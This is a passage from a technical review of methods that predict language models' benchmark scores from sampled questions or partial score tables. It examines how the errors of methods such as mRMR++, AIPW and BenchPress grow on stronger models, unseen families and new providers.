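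The mRMR++ rankings also got much worse. Kendall's tau fell from 0.835 to 0.511, which means the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from about 8% to about 24%. For random sampling, tau fell only slightly, from 0.770 to 0.758.

The predictor still had the target's answers to 10% of the questions, and this test did not exclude the target's relatives from the source models. The difficulty was turning those answers into a score. Questions that separate weak models from middling ones can be easy for a strong model, and two strong models that get nearly all of them right receive similar estimates from the regression. The penalty on large weights also keeps estimates close to the source models' scores. In the family test, by contrast, the source models covered the whole range of scores, so a Llama or Granite model was usually no stronger than the models used to fit the regression.

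The sizes of the errors suggest that mRMR++ underestimated almost all the strong models. On the random-model split, its mean absolute error was about 80% of its root mean squared error, the usual ratio when errors scatter around zero. For the strong models the ratio was 93% (10.54 against 11.36 points), so the misses were similar in size. Bowyer and colleagues saw a milder bias in their ordinary test, where mRMR++ overestimated the weakest models and underestimated the strongest.

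The error of gp-IRT rose only to 4.28 points. Its formula allows a new model to have a higher ability than any source model, which probably explains why its error rose less.

### Eleven methods on nineteen benchmarks

Methods other than mRMR++ also fail on stronger models. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, 18 for language models and one, ImageNet, for image classifiers. In the ordinary test, they used a random 75% of the models as source models. In the extrapolation test, they used the weakest half to predict the scores of the top 30%. They repeated each test 100 times.

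The table gives mean absolute errors in points, averaged over the benchmarks, for five of the methods.

| Method | Random-model split, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Random-model split, 200 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Ridge regression on random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 | 1.5 | 11.1 |
| Ridge regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 | 1.4 | 11.1 |
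| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

On the random-model split, a ridge regression on randomly chosen questions did better than gp-IRT, which chooses its questions carefully. Searching through 10,000 sets of questions improved the regression's predictions only slightly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from learning how scores on the sampled questions relate to the full score. This learned relation made predictions worse for stronger models, where both ridge methods had nearly three times the error of random sampling. Quadrupling the number of questions barely reduced their error.

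This study is not independent of the one by Bowyer and colleagues, which took its leaderboard data from Zhang and colleagues. Seven of the 19 benchmarks and their 448 models are therefore the same. The other 12 extend the finding to further data.

### How AIPW corrects its own bias

The one method that beat random sampling on average in both tests was augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which Zhang and colleagues adapted from the statistics of missing data. It begins with the target's answers to *n* randomly chosen questions out of *N*. A ridge regression then learns to predict whether the target gets a question right from which source models got it right. Each data point in this regression is a question, whereas in mRMR++ each data point is a source model. The regression gives a predicted mark for every question on the benchmark, and the final estimate is

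*s* + (1 − *n*/*N*) × (*p*_rest − *p*_sample),

where *s* is the target's actual percentage on the sample, *p*_sample is the average predicted mark on the same questions and *p*_rest is the average predicted mark on all the others.

Suppose the target gets 70% right on 100 questions out of 1,000, and the predicted marks average 5 points lower on the other 900. The sample was probably a little easy, so the estimate becomes 70 − 0.9 × 5, or 65.5%.

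Now suppose the regression underestimates the target by 10 points on every question. Both predicted averages are then 10 points too low, so their difference doesn't change and the estimate is still 65.5%. The source models only correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. If they contain no useful information about the target, the correction is close to zero and the estimate is roughly the plain sample percentage.

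This protection comes with lower accuracy in ordinary conditions. AIPW needs a random sample, so it can't concentrate on the most informative questions. It also doesn't use the relation between sample marks and full scores across models, which is very reliable when the target resembles the source models. On Bowyer and colleagues' random-model split, AIPW's error was 3.02 points, over 50% higher than mRMR++'s 1.93.

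The gain over random sampling is also limited. According to Zhang and colleagues, AIPW reduces the variance of the estimate by at most a share of

ρ² / (1 + *n*/*N*),

where ρ is here the correlation between the target's predicted and actual marks. If ρ is 0.5 and the sample is a small part of the benchmark, the variance falls by about 25% and the typical error by 13%. In the extrapolation test, AIPW's error was 12.6% lower than that of random sampling with 50 questions, but only 2.3% lower with 200.

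Doubling the number of randomly sampled questions can reduce error more than switching to another prediction method. On stronger models, random sampling with 100 questions had an error of 3.1 points, against 4.0 for AIPW with 50. On the random-model split, however, the best ridge method had an error of 2.7 points with 50 questions, against 3.3 for random sampling with 100. These averages do not support Zhang and colleagues' statement that random sampling with twice the data beats every other method even on that split.

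### Choosing a better random sample

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, also start from random sampling but try to avoid unrepresentative samples. They point out that related models share their sampling errors, because a sample that is too easy for one model is usually too easy for the others. For models that get about 60% of a large benchmark right, a score from 100 random questions has a typical error of about 4.9 points. If the marks of any two models correlate at 0.36, then by their formula about 2.9 points of this error is a shift common to all the models, which testing more models does not average away.

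A common shift changes the models' scores but has little effect on their order. This may be why random sampling ranked models fairly well in the tests by Bowyer and colleagues. On the random-model split, its error was 83% larger than mRMR++'s, but it misordered only 11.5% of model pairs, compared with 8.2% for mRMR++.

BestRand, Ling and colleagues' method, draws many random samples from a pool of questions that a few inexpensive models have already answered. It keeps the sample on which those models' average scores are closest to their averages on the whole pool. It then uses the target model's plain percentage on that sample as the estimate, without fitting a regression that could fail on a stronger model.

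On 44 text benchmarks, with 10% of the questions, BestRand had a mean absolute error of 2.67 points, compared with 3.17 for random sampling, 3.26 for tinyBenchmarks (the set of methods that includes gp-IRT) and 6.78 for Anchor Points. Random sampling was slightly better than tinyBenchmarks here, but gp-IRT was clearly better than random sampling in both earlier studies, so the order of the methods depends on the set-up.

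Ling and colleagues also report that BestRand reduced error by 21.8% on average when the target models differed from the source models in score range, family or release date. That average combines three kinds of difference, so it can't be compared directly with the family gaps that Bowyer and colleagues measured.

### Similarity and early evidence on families

A target can differ from the source models without being stronger. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared each target's error with its similarity to the source models, which they defined for a pair of models as

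(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models that each get 80% of the questions right would agree on 68% of them by chance. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues averaged this similarity over all the source models. They also adjusted the errors because scores near 0% or 100% are easier to estimate.

Almost every method except random sampling had larger errors on targets that were less similar to the source models. AIPW's errors also grew, because its correction becomes less precise when the source models' results are poor predictors of the target's. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 images had a lower average error than random sampling with 100, but it did worse on the least similar models.

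For ridge regression on random questions, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. That can still be a weak relation, since a correlation of −0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variance. Similarity is also a poor indicator of whether the source models include one from the target's family. It is averaged over 336 source models, so one close relative barely changes it, and the target can still count as dissimilar.

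In 2023, Vivek and colleagues studied how a model's confidence in the right answer to one question predicts its confidence on another, using 87 combinations of model and prompt on six language tasks. They fitted these relations on one model family and tested them on the others. Relations fitted on 27 BERT-type models, an older kind of language model, transferred poorly, although most errors between families were low. Using source models from all the families gave the best results, so Vivek and colleagues recommend a diverse set of source models.

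The BERT result may not be due only to model family, because Vivek and colleagues had trained the BERT-type models on each task, while the other models only received instructions in a prompt. On one ambiguous film review, for example, prompted models that were more confident on other reviews tended to be less confident in the official label, but the BERT-type models did not show this pattern.

In another experiment, they chose questions using ten freely available source models, none from OpenAI, and then ranked OpenAI models. Averaged over sets of 1 to 30 questions, Kendall's tau was 0.57 with the weighted anchor points and 0.50 with random questions. When the source models and the ranked models both came from a mixture of all the families, tau was 0.61 and 0.53. Anchor points therefore kept most of their advantage on a provider absent from the source models, although the two experiments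 ranked different models.

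## Holding out each family in eleven tables of benchmark scores

Smola's predictor estimates a new model's benchmark scores from its scores on five other whole benchmarks, rather than from a few sampled answers. Smola tested it on unseen model families in eleven tables of scores. In eight of them, its R² was lower than on a random split of models, and the drop ranged from almost nothing to nearly half its value on the random split.

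### Filling in the other scores

The method first puts all the benchmarks on one scale, by subtracting the source models' mean from each score and dividing by their standard deviation. A standardised score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the average source model. The method then uses the source models to estimate the correlation between every pair of benchmarks. If *z*_A stands for the new model's standardised scores on the selected benchmarks, its predicted score on another benchmark *j* is

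*ẑ*_j = *R*_jA *R*_AA⁻¹ *z*_A.

Here *R*_jA lists the correlations between benchmark *j* and the selected benchmarks, and *R*_AA is the table of correlations among the selected benchmarks. Statisticians call the result a Gaussian conditional mean because it is the expected score on *j*, given the scores on the selected benchmarks, when all the scores follow a joint normal distribution. Real scores don't follow one (Smola's tests rejected normality for all 57 MMLU subjects), but the formula still gives the best linear prediction for any distribution with these correlations.

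With one known benchmark and one to predict, the formula multiplies the model's known score, measured in standard deviations from the average, by the correlation between the benchmarks. Suppose the source models average 50% on a science test, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 40% on a coding test, with a standard deviation of 15. The two tests correlate at 0.8. A new model gets 65% in science, which is 1.5 standard deviations above average. Its predicted coding score is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 standard deviations above average, or 40 + 1.2 × 15 = 58%.

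A second known score changes the weights. Suppose a mathematics test correlates with coding at 0.8, as science does, and with science at 0.6. Science and mathematics then each get a weight of 0.8 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.5, because their information partly overlaps. If the new model is 0.5 standard deviations above average in mathematics, its predicted coding score falls to 1.0 standard deviation above average, or 55%.

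Every number in this calculation except the new model's own scores comes from the source models, so the formula does not adjust for a new developer's unusual strength in coding.

Smola compared several rules for choosing the five benchmarks. The results below use facility location, which Smola took from *Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). This rule takes each benchmark's highest correlation with any member of the chosen set, then adds these up across the table to score the set. Smola builds the set one benchmark at a time, adding the one that raises the total most. On MMLU, the first five choices were professional psychology, the best substitute for 27 other subjects; a subject called miscellaneous, the best substitute for 21; elementary mathematics; college mathematics; and abstract algebra.

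### The results for eleven tables

For the random-model split, Smola divided the models into ten random groups, predicted each group from the other nine and repeated this five times. For the family test, Smola held out one family at a time and used only the remaining models to calculate the means and correlations and to choose the five benchmarks.

The definition of a family varies between the tables. In MMLU, MERGED, BenchPress and the two Open LLM Leaderboard tables, models are grouped by keywords in their names, such as "llama" or "qwen". In the two MTEB tables, they are grouped by organisation on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and in the Epoch and HELM tables by developer. Smola held out a family only if it had at least 40 models on MMLU, or at least six or seven on most other tables. Models without an identifiable family always stayed among the source models.

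MTEB tests embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can search and compare the texts. MERGED combines nine public collections of language-model results. It covers 118 models and has scores in only 31.2% of its cells. BenchPress is an earlier version of the table compiled by Zeng and Papailiopoulos.

The last column of the table below shows how much the five benchmarks chosen without a family overlap with the five chosen from all the models. Smola calculated the changes in R² from unrounded figures, so a few are off by 0.001 from the difference between the two R² columns.

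| Table | Families held out | R², random-model split | R², unseen family | Change | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Lite | 6 | 0.719 | 0.382 | −0.337 | 0.94 |
| MTEB-2026 (MTEB with newer models) | 15 | 0.764 | 0.602 | −0.162 | 0.93 |
| MTEB | 10 | 0.767 | 0.621 | −0.147 | 0.88 |
| Epoch (Epoch AI's collection) | 11 | 0.475 | 0.369 | −0.106 | 0.35 |
| HELM MMLU | 6 | 0.780 | 0.748 | −0.031 | 0.64 |
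| Open LLM Leaderboard v1 | 5 | 0.844 | 0.822 | −0.023 | 0.87 |
| MMLU | 8 | 0.919 | 0.899 | −0.020 | 1.00 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 9 | 0.736 | 0.726 | −0.010 | 0.89 |
| BenchPress | 6 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.000 | 0.14 |
| MERGED | 9 | 0.614 | 0.663 | +0.048 | 0.15 |
| HELM Classic | 4 | 0.541 | 0.683 | +0.141 | 0.58 |

A small fall in R² can mean a sizeable rise in error if R² was high. On MMLU, the share of variation the predictor missed rose from 8.1% to 10.1%, which corresponds to a typical error about 12% larger. This is similar to the increase for gp-IRT on the five families that Bowyer and colleagues held out. By the same calculation, the typical error rose by about 28% on MTEB and 48% on HELM Lite. These percentages are approximate because the conversion assumes that the held-out models lie about as far from the source mean in both tests.

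On BenchPress, the predictor was hardly better than a constant guess on the random-model split, so it had almost no accuracy to lose when whole families were held out. Its unchanged R² therefore doesn't show that unseen families are easy to predict. The table has so few scores that the estimated correlations were badly wrong. Under another selection rule, called explained variance, they implied an R² of 0.756 on the random-model split, but the actual value was −0.085.

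The eleven results also overlap, because MTEB-2026 extends MTEB and three of the tables contain the same 57 MMLU subjects. The loss on those three tables was small, between 0.020 and 0.031. One reason may be that scores on the MMLU subjects depend largely on a single general ability, which can be estimated from a few of the target's own scores, whatever its family. MTEB, HELM Lite and Epoch cover more varied tasks, so a family can be unusually strong or weak in more areas.

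Version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard doesn't fit this explanation well, because it lost only 0.010 even though its tasks come from six different benchmarks. Family labels may be part of the reason. On this leaderboard, as on MMLU, a fine-tune whose name doesn't mention its base model stays among the source models when Smola holds out the rest of its family. Smola notes that this makes the MMLU loss too low. But the loss is also small on HELM MMLU, where the labels are developers' names from the metadata, so labels can't fully explain the small losses.

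### Differences between families

The averages conceal wide differences between families. Smola gives separate results for four of the tables.

| Table | Lowest R² | Median R² | Highest R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.808 (Solar) | 0.908 | 0.957 (GPT) |
| MTEB | 0.318 (Jina AI) | 0.614 | 0.868 (Minish Lab) |
| MERGED | 0.561 (Claude) | 0.671 | 0.853 (Gemma) |
| BenchPress | −0.264 (Llama) | 0.115 | 0.301 (Gemini) |

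On MTEB, R² was higher than in the random-model split for three of the ten held-out families (Minish Lab, BAAI and Alibaba-NLP) but far lower for Jina AI and Snowflake. The average loss of 0.147 therefore may not apply to a new embedding model from an unfamiliar organisation.

One family can also account for much of an average difference. On MMLU, the mean over the eight families was 0.020 below the random-model split. Without Solar, the mean over the other seven would be 0.008 below.

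Smola gives no confidence intervals for the family results, because the families are few and not interchangeable as random draws would be. Treating them as a random sample anyway gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty. For the ten MTEB families, the 95% interval for the mean R² would be about ±0.13, so a loss of 0.147 would be just distinguishable from zero. For the eight MMLU families, the interval would be about ±0.04, twice the size of the loss. Neither calculation includes the uncertainty in the random-model result.

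### A different selection or a different family

Removing a family can reduce accuracy in two ways. The remaining source models may lead to a choice of less informative benchmarks for testing the new model. Or the choice may stay the same, but the new family's scores may relate to one another differently from those of other families.

The overlap column helps to separate the two. It shows the Jaccard index, which is the number of benchmarks in both selections divided by the number in either. Two sets of five with four in common contain six different benchmarks, so their index is 4/6, or 0.67. On MMLU the index was 1.00, so Smola's rule selected the same five subjects whichever family was held out. It was 0.88 on MTEB and 0.94 on HELM Lite. Since the selected benchmarks hardly changed, the losses on these tables must come mainly from differences in the held-out models.

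Having fewer source models doesn't explain the losses on MMLU and MTEB either. In another experiment, Smola fitted the predictor on a random tenth of the models instead of nine tenths. On MMLU, R² fell by only 0.001, compared with 0.020 in the family test. On MTEB, it fell from 0.767 to 0.642, still less than it fell when a single family was removed. A random tenth of the MTEB models includes members of many families, and this variety seems to matter more than the number of models.

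On MERGED, by contrast, the overlap was only 0.15, so the selections shared little more than one benchmark on average, yet R² was higher than on the random-model split. The low overlap has little to do with families. When Smola dropped a random fifth of the source models instead, the selections overlapped just as little (0.14), again without a loss of accuracy. Many benchmarks in the table are about equally good substitutes for the rest, so small changes in the data determine which of them the rule picks.

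On HELM Lite, the best selection rule also changed when the family was unseen. Facility location had a higher R² than five randomly chosen benchmarks on the random-model split (0.719 compared with 0.669), but a lower one on unseen families (0.382 compared with 0.471). Choosing benchmarks by their correlations among known developers' models may therefore have made predictions worse for new developers' models, although six families are too few to be sure. On MMLU, MTEB and MERGED, facility location and explained variance remained the two best rules.

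### Why R² can exaggerate or hide a family gap

The two R² columns average the results differently. In each random split, Smola adds up the squared errors of all the held-out models before calculating R², then averages R² over the 50 splits. In the family test, Smola calculates R² for each family and takes the plain mean, so a family of seven models counts as much as one of several hundred.

This difference can change R² even if every prediction stays the same. Suppose the squared errors add up to 10 in each of two families, and the squared distances of their scores from the source mean add up to 100 in the first family and 20 in the second. R² is then 0.90 for the first and 0.50 for the second, with a mean of 0.70. Pooling the families gives 1 − 20/120, or 0.83, so the family test would appear to show a loss of 0.13. If the predictor did badly on the first family and well on the second,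 the test could instead show an apparent gain.

Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, compared the two approaches in simulations with a known true R². Pooling all the errors gave an unbiased estimate. Calculating R² for each held-out group and then averaging gave values that were too low when the predictors carried little information. Small groups also make R² very uncertain. In real data on 62 rapeseed plants, Hawinkel and colleagues predicted seed number from gene activity with an R² of 0.42 and a standard error of 0.20.

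These problems make the gain of 0.141 on HELM Classic weak evidence that unseen families are easier to predict. The gain is an average over four families in a small table. Even on the random-model split, the difference in R² between facility location and explained variance had a 95% interval from −0.386 to +0.764.

R² also depends on how far a family's average lies from that of the source models, because Smola measures the variation from the source mean. Let *E* be the mean squared error, *s*² the variance of the family's scores around their own mean, and *d* the distance between that mean and the source mean. Then

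*R*² = 1 − *E* / (*s*² + *d*²).

Suppose a family's three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on a benchmark where the source models average 50%, and the predictions are 70%, 74% and 80%. The mean squared error is 45.3, *s*² is 66.7 and *d*² is 900, so R² is 0.95. Measured from the family's own mean, R² is 1 − 45.3/66.7, or 0.32. The higher figure comes mostly from predicting that the family is strong, which almost any of its members' own scores would show. The predictor is much less accurate about the differences between the three models.

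Both versions are valid. Someone who wants a rough score for an unfamiliar model benefits from knowing its general level, and nobody knows a new family's mean in advance. But Smola's version can make a family far above or below the average look easy to predict, and a family near the average look hard, even if the errors in points are the same. On MMLU, for example, the GPT family probably includes many old open models such as GPT-2. If these scored far below the average, that would help to explain the family's R² of 0.957. The difference between Jina AI and Minish Lab may have a similar cause. Smola doesn't report family results measured from each family's own mean, so readers can't tell how much of the spread comes from this effect.

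### Newer models in the same tables

Smola also tested the predictor on newer models in four of the collections, using the older models to choose the benchmarks and estimate the correlations. As a control, Smola drew 50 random splits with the same numbers of models on each side.

| Table and cut-off | Older models | Newer models | R², newer models | R², random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2, October 2024 | 1,252 | 3,229 | 0.717 | 0.700 |
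| Open LLM Leaderboard v2, January 2025 | 2,593 | 1,888 | 0.736 | 0.698 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2, March 2025 | 4,144 | 334 | 0.765 | 0.698 |
| HELM Lite, first release | 30 | 61 | 0.718 | 0.694 |
| MTEB-2026, March 2026 | 263 | 57 | 0.734 | 0.784 |
| Epoch, July 2024 | 83 | 194 | 0.882 | 0.365 |
| Epoch, January 2025 | 119 | 158 | 0.635 | 0.409 |

Version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard shows no loss at any of the three dates, consistent with its very small loss in the family test. Its dates are when models were submitted to the leaderboard, and many later submissions may well be fine-tunes of base models already in the table. Smola left out the mathematics tasks because their scoring changed while the leaderboard was running, which could have looked like a change in the models.

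On HELM Lite, R² for the newer models was only 0.371 when measured from their own mean, which is 0.311 below the control on the same measure. The other selection rules lost a similar amount. The newer models were therefore harder to tell apart than randomly chosen ones. This loss doesn't appear when R² includes credit for predicting the shift in the average. Smola found a similar family loss on HELM Lite, 0.337, but measured it from the source mean, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

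The effect is even stronger in the Epoch table, where newer models score far above older ones and the predictor seemed to do much better on them than on randomly chosen models. At the January 2025 cut-off, R² fell from 0.635 to −0.963 when Smola measured it from the newer models' own mean, and no selection rule had a value above zero. Missing results in the table add to the difficulty, because the predictor can only be scored on models that already have a result on at least one selected benchmark. At the July 2024 cut-off, only 65 of the 194 newer models did.

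On MTEB-2026, the loss on newer models was 0.050, less than a third of the 0.162 lost on unseen families. One would expect a smaller loss if many newer models come from organisations already in the table. But the newer models had results for only 44% of the tasks, compared with 72% for the control models, so part of the loss on newer models may be due to missing scores.

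## Removing a provider's models or removing similar models: BenchPress

BenchPress, the predictor that Zeng and Papailiopoulos designed for their own table, is far more accurate than Smola's predictor was on an earlier version of that table, so its accuracy has further to fall when related models are missing. Before predicting a model's hidden scores, they removed either all other models from its provider (the company that released it) or all models with similar scores. Only removing similar models had a statistically significant effect. They conclude that BenchPress depends on similar score profiles rather than on provider identity, but their experiments don't rule out a provider effect.

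The 84 models in the table come from 13 providers. OpenAI has 20, Google 12, Anthropic and Alibaba 11 each, and DeepSeek 9, while Cohere, ByteDance and Mistral have one each. On average, a model has known scores on 31 of the 133 benchmarks.

### How BenchPress fills in a missing score

BenchPress first converts each percentage score *s* to its logit, log(*s* / (100 − *s*)). On this scale, an increase from 90% to 95% is about as large as one from 50% to 68%, which helps on benchmarks where the best models all score near 100%. BenchPress then standardises the results for each benchmark, as Smola's method does.

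Next, it approximates a model's standardised score on a benchmark by

*a* + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂.

Here *a* is the average of the model's known standardised scores, *u*₁ and *u*₂ describe the model, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ describe the benchmark. The table of products has rank 2 because two numbers per model and two per benchmark generate every entry. The full formula also includes an overall mean and a benchmark mean, but the standardisation has set both to zero.

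To find the *u* and *v* values, BenchPress minimises the squared errors on the known scores plus a small penalty on large values. It uses alternating least squares, which holds the benchmark values fixed and solves for the model values by ridge regression, then does the reverse, and repeats this many times. BenchPress runs this procedure from ten random starting points and averages the results.

Suppose a model's known scores average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, the model's numbers are 0.5 and −0.4, and a benchmark's numbers are 0.6 and 0.5. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives a correction of 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, so the predicted standardised score is 0.8 + 0.10 = 0.9. If the benchmark's logits have a mean of 0.4 (a score of about 60%) and a standard deviation of 1, the predicted logit is 1.3, which converts back to about 79%.

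The target's relatives affect this prediction only through the benchmark's mean, standard deviation and two numbers. BenchPress can therefore capture little of a pattern found in only one family, unless the pattern coincides with one of its two factors. The first factor tracks general capability, and the second separates long-context and coding benchmarks from agentic search and competition mathematics. The second may coincide with a pattern specific to Anthropic's models, since four of the five models with the highest values on it are Claude models.

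### The ordinary test

In the ordinary test, which hides half of each model's known scores, BenchPress has a median error of 4.6 points, compared with 10.0 for always predicting the benchmark's mean on the logit scale. In August 2026, Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeated the test on a larger table of 129 models and 253 benchmarks and found a median error of 4.4 points.

This is an easier test than a random-model split because no model is held out completely. On average, the predictor receives about 15 of the target model's own scores. For GPT-5, which has 67 known scores, it receives more than 30.

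Zeng and Papailiopoulos also checked whether two factors were still the best choice without near-duplicates of the target. They held out the newest 17 models together and predicted each from the older models and two thirds of its own scores. Two factors again gave the lowest error on the logit scale. Older siblings remained in the data, although they describe this as a test without siblings. For example, they could use GPT-5.1 to predict GPT-5.5.

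### The two removals

For the removal experiments, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid the same halves as in the ordinary test and compared each model's error before and after they removed other data. They used a paired Wilcoxon test, which ranks the changes in error by size and compares the sum of the ranks for increases with the sum for decreases. The p-value is the probability of a difference between these sums at least as large as the one observed if the removal had no effect. The table also includes two related experiments.

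| What they removed | p-value, percentage error | p-value, error in points |
|---|---|---|
| All other models from the target's provider | 0.011 | 0.094 |
| All models whose scores correlate with the target's at 0.95 or more | < 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Three quarters of the scores that the most similar model shares with the target | 0.033 | 0.309 |
| Half of the target's own visible scores | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

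Zeng and Papailiopoulos count a factor as important only if both p-values are below 0.01. By this rule, the target model's own scores and the presence of similar models are important, but its provider's other models are not. Removing some of the most similar model's scores had no clear effect either, perhaps because other similar models remained.

The provider result depends on a strict threshold. Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran 32 tests, so they applied a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. They set that limit at 1%, which gives a p-value cut-off of 0.004. With the same correction at the more common 5%, the effect of removing a provider's models would be significant for percentage error (p = 0.011) but not for error in points (p = 0.094).

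A non-significant result also doesn't show that the effect is zero. The size of the effect would be more informative, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos show it only in a bar chart without numbers. The p-values give a rough idea of how consistent the changes were. If the test included all 81 models that share a provider with another model, a p-value of 0.011 means that changes in one direction made up about 66% of the rank total, and 0.094 means about 61%. With no effect, the expected share is 50%. The test is two-sided, so these p-values alone don't show whether the errors mostly rose or fell.

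The 81 models are not independent, either. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos remove models from the same provider, two OpenAI models lose almost the same source models, so their errors may change in similar ways. The test doesn't account for this, which can make its p-values too small. This weakens both the evidence for a provider effect and the evidence that similar models matter.

For error in points, the effect of removing similar models is statistically significant (p = 0.004), and the effect of removing the provider's models is not (p = 0.094). The difference between the two effects could still be due to chance, so these p-values don't show that similar models matter more than models from the same provider. A direct test would compare the two changes in error model by model.

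### Similar models and related models

The two removals overlap because other models from the same provider are often among the most similar to a given model. Removing all similar models therefore removes many from the same provider, so part of the change may be a family effect. Removing only the provider's models leaves similar models from other providers, which can make up for much of the loss.

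Two models' scores can also reach a correlation of 0.95 largely because some benchmarks are easier than others. For example, if one model scores 90%, 70%, 40% and 20% on four benchmarks and another scores 85%, 72%, 35% and 25%, their scores correlate at 0.99. If Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated the correlations from scores like these, many unrelated models would pass the threshold, and removing similar models could take out far more models than removing a provider's models. They compared each removal with the complete table, not with a table missing the same number of randomly chosen models, so part of the effect could come from having less data. Still, similarity to the source models also mattered for almost all the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested.

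Grouping models by provider also differs from grouping them by family. The table lists DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B under DeepSeek, although it is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further. Removing DeepSeek's other models therefore leaves the Llama models related to it in the table. Removing OpenAI's models takes out everything from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, including many that probably help little in predicting the target's scores. Three providers have only one model in the table, so they have no other models to remove.

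Removing a provider can also leave a benchmark with very few scores. OpenAI's internal test of instruction following, for example, probably has few results for other companies' models. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) includes an example of the error this can cause. It tests MatrixFormer, a newer method for filling in tables, on randomly held-out models. In one round, one of the selected benchmarks had only two source scores, and a held-out model scored 15 standard deviations above their mean. The error of kernel ridge regression in that round rose to 1.41 standard deviations, against 0.72 for MatrixFormer. An error like this comes from a lack of data on the benchmark, whether or not the missing models are related to the target.

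Most importantly, the provider test left about half of the target model's own scores visible. With that many scores, related models may add little, so the result applies to a new model that someone has already tested quite widely. Repeating the removal with only one or three visible scores would show whether related models matter more when the target has few scores.

Some evidence also suggests that providers differ. Epoch AI suggests that the distinctive profile of Claude models reflects Anthropic's deliberate focus on agentic coding. Providers may also test their models differently. About half of the scores in the BenchPress table come from the model's own provider, and a different testing set-up can change a score by more than 5 points.

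Helm and colleagues always exclude other models from the target's developer when they test predictors. With those models excluded, a low-rank method based on BenchPress had a mean absolute error of 10.5 points on a table of 93 models and 18 tasks with about half the cells known. With ten models, the error was 13.9 points. Helm and colleagues call their errors conservative, which assumes that including the developer's other models would have improved the predictions. They don't report comparable errors with those models included, so their results do not measure the family gap.

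### Predicting new releases

In their release-date test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos used 27 target models, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025, each with more than 20 known scores. For each model, they revealed one, five or ten scores at random and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

The figure for ten scores is too optimistic, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos count every revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Grok 3 Beta, for example, has 21 known scores. When ten are revealed, ten of the 21 errors are zero, so the reported median error of 0.5 points is the smallest error among the 11 real predictions.

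The distortion is smaller for models with many known scores. For the ten target models with at least 40 known scores, the median errors were about 9.7, 5.6 and 4.0 points. A model's own scores still help a great deal, but going from five to ten helps less than it does in the overall figures.

Four of the 27 targets had no earlier model from the same provider in the table, so this test also includes a small natural experiment on new providers. The last three columns show median errors in points.

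| Target | Known scores | Older models | One own score | Five own scores | Ten own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 21 | 27 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 45 | 51 | 7.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| GLM-4.6 (Zhipu AI) | 27 | 55 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| MiniMax-M2 (MiniMax) | 28 | 57 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Median of these four | | | 6.9 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Median of the other 23 | | | 9.3 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

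The four newcomers were no harder to predict than the rest, even when only one of each model's own scores was known. This agrees with Zeng and Papailiopoulos's view that a provider's earlier models are not essential. But four models are too few to rule out a sizeable gap, and a new provider's model may still resemble existing ones. Kimi K2, for example, has a similar architecture to DeepSeek-V3, which was already in the table.

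The age of the source models also makes a difference. Zeng and Papailiopoulos divided all 84 models into three equal groups by release date and predicted the scores of the newest group, revealing three scores for each target. Errors were lower when they fitted BenchPress on the middle group than on the oldest (p = 0.002 on both measures). Both groups contain 28 models, so the number of models can't explain the difference. However, the middle group is closer to the targets in ability and contains closer relatives, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, while the oldest group has GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of recent models from that of close relatives.

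Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that BenchPress can't reliably predict a model whose profile has no close neighbour in the table. Their 90% prediction intervals are about 27 points wide. They set this width using errors on hidden scores of models already in the table, with those models' other scores and the scores of related models still available. The intervals may therefore miss the true score more than 10% of the time for the first model of an unfamiliar family.

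### A language model that knows the names

One can also ask a language model to estimate the missing score instead of fitting a predictor to the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the target model's visible scores and five similar models as examples, each with its score on the benchmark being predicted. One version of the prompt used the real names of the models and benchmarks, and the other replaced those names with labels such as "Benchmark A".

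| Predictor | Real names | Median error (points) | Median percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | yes | 3.50 | 5.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | no | 4.70 | 7.89 |
| BenchPress | no | 4.63 | 7.77 |

GPT-5.5 was about as accurate as BenchPress when the prompt left out names, and its error was about a quarter lower when the prompt included them. The names may have let GPT-5.5 use published scores from its training data, or information about what a benchmark measures and how a provider's models usually perform on it. The prompt with names also stated the benchmark's scale, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos's comparison doesn't show how much each kind of information contributed.

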